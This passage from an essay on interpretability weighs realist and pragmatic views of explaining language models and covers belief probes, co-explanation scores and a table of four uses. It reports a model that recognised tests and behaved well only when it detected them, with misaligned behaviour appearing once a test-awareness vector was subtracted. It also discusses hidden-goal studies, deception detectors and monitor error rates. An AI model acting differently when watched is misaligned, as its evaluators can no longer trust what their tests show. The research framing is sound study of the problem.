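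Realists can accept coarse explanations. Yetman borrows the example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. An explanation in terms of the squirrel's goal and its map of the garden covers all these cases, while a neuron-by-neuron explanation would differ for each. Realists still take the goal and the map to be states of the squirrel.

The realist standard for explanations also depends partly on usefulness, which is a difficulty for the realist position. A complete copy of the network would match every activation but explain nothing, so an explanation must leave something out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that how much it may leave out depends on what people want it for.

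Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each network has a single ideal explanation, and this is hard to reconcile with the many explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for tiny networks. Their own companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), begins with two research groups whose explanations of a model on the same algorithmic task were inconsistent. It proposes choosing between explanations by their virtues, such as simplicity and success on new data. One of these virtues, *co-explanation*, is how much better an explanation $E$ predicts the observations $x_i$ together than separately:

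$$\ln \frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

A purely behavioural variable can do well by this measure. In the toy example, a belief is either 0.3 or 0.7 and a model answers two yes-or-no questions. Under the fit, the probability of a yes is 0.37 for the first question and 0.48 for the second, and the probability of two yeses is 0.32. The product of the first two probabilities is 0.18, so the score for two yeses is about 0.60. An explanation that treated the answers as unrelated would score 0. The measure can therefore favour a common belief over unrelated answers, but it doesn't show that the belief is in the network.

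### Behaviour before mechanism

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that research on what language models believe should start from behaviour, because researchers cannot tell from activations which mental state they are studying. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely *accepting* it, which means treating it as true for some practical purpose. A doctor may treat a patient as infected without believing it, because a missed infection would be dangerous. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with the stakes. A probe trained on true and false sentences cannot separate the two. To do that, a researcher has to keep the evidence fixed, raise the stakes and see what changes.

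They support this with a case from neuroscience. Researchers had studied how weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with an electric field, respond to signals that cover the whole body. Observing the fish hunt showed that prey produces narrow, local signals. When researchers applied such signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

This is a good reason to study behaviour first, but not to stop there, because the discovery was a mechanism. The criticism of probes is also partly a criticism of their training data. Researchers could vary the stakes in the sentences and then look for activations that depend only on the evidence. Friedman and Duede call designing such data a research task in itself, and they accept that work on mechanisms is worth pursuing.

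### Judging by results

Pragmatists ask whether an explanation helps predict or control a model. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead measure its progress on *proxy tasks*, measurable problems that stand in for a larger goal.

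The team's main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the vector from a single pair of prompts and understood little of what was happening inside the model. SAEs did no better, although researchers had put far more work into them.

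Because the researchers changed the activations, their result goes beyond a behavioural description. The pragmatists stopped demanding a complete mechanism but kept using internals. Interpreting the 8% still depends on the causal question of whether subtracting the vector removed the model's awareness of being tested or made it less careful in general. Google DeepMind's team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. One could check by subtracting the vector on prompts that the model does not treat as tests. If the vector affects only awareness of tests, behaviour on those prompts should hardly change.

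Critics worry about what this approach leaves out. A commenter on the forum post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Another post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that only work that beat a simple baseline will survive, whether or not it produced understanding.

The team replies that a task can test understanding directly. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it. Tasks can also expose mistaken expectations. The team had predicted that probes built on SAE units would work better on new kinds of input, but this mostly proved false. The reconstruction measures it had relied on in 2024 could not have tested that prediction. This answers much of the criticism, but a task covers only the kinds of understanding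 its designers thought to test. The team warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions and still miss strategic deception.

### Four uses and what each requires

How much evidence is enough depends on what someone wants to do with the description.

| Use | What must be true | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting replies to similar prompts | The variable predicts replies that were not used in the fit | The new prompts differ in a way that matters |
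| Comparing models | The variable measures the same thing in each model | The models differ in scale or in the cases scored |
| Detecting a hidden state while a model runs | Some function of the activations indicates the state, with known error rates | The signal is missing in new situations |
| Repairing a fault inside the network | Changing a stated part removes the fault and little else | Another pathway produces the same fault |

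A behavioural variable is enough to forecast what a model will do in similar situations, even if nobody has located that variable inside the model. The difficulty is deciding which situations count as similar. Friedman and Duede list four things that can change a model's situation: its weights and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools available to it, and the earlier conversation it can draw on. A forecast that worked last month may fail after a company adds a search tool, so researchers should repeat the test behind the forecast after such changes.

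Comparing models doesn't require an internal variable either, but the comparison has to be fair. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which a program could read all sixteen of a model's answers. In the werewolf games, this left all 500 cases for GPT-5.6 Terra but only 63% for Llama 3.1 70B. If Llama's unreadable answers came mostly from harder games, its score overstates its performance and the real gap between the models is larger. Scoring both models only on the games that both completed would remove this problem. Also, a fitted belief of 0.7 means the same thing in two models only if both use stated probabilities in the same way.

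Behaviour alone cannot reveal a hidden state when different states lead to the same reply. The Sonnet tests gave 0%, as they would have for a well-behaved model. A monitor therefore has to read the activations, though it needs only an association between them and the state. Its error rates matter a great deal if the state is rare. Suppose the state is present in 100 of 100,000 replies, and a probe detects 95% of these but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It then gives 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. Evidence that the network uses the signal is not strictly necessary, but it makes the monitor more trustworthy, because further training could remove a signal that is only a by-product without changing the behaviour.

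A behavioural description helps least with repair, because it doesn't show where to intervene. In the earlier example of two networks that add up risk points, one correction would fix both the screening answer and the bet in the first network, but only one of them in the second. A company can sometimes fix a model by retraining it on better data, without knowing where the fault was. But anyone who wants to edit the network needs causal evidence about the part they plan to change.

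To correct a fault crudely, it may be enough to know that subtracting a certain vector reduces it on the kinds of prompt where it occurs, without knowing the full mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that monitoring and steering a model may require less precise explanations than guaranteeing its behaviour. To guarantee that a fault won't return on untested inputs, researchers would have to show that no other pathway can produce it, including pathways that become active only after the repair.
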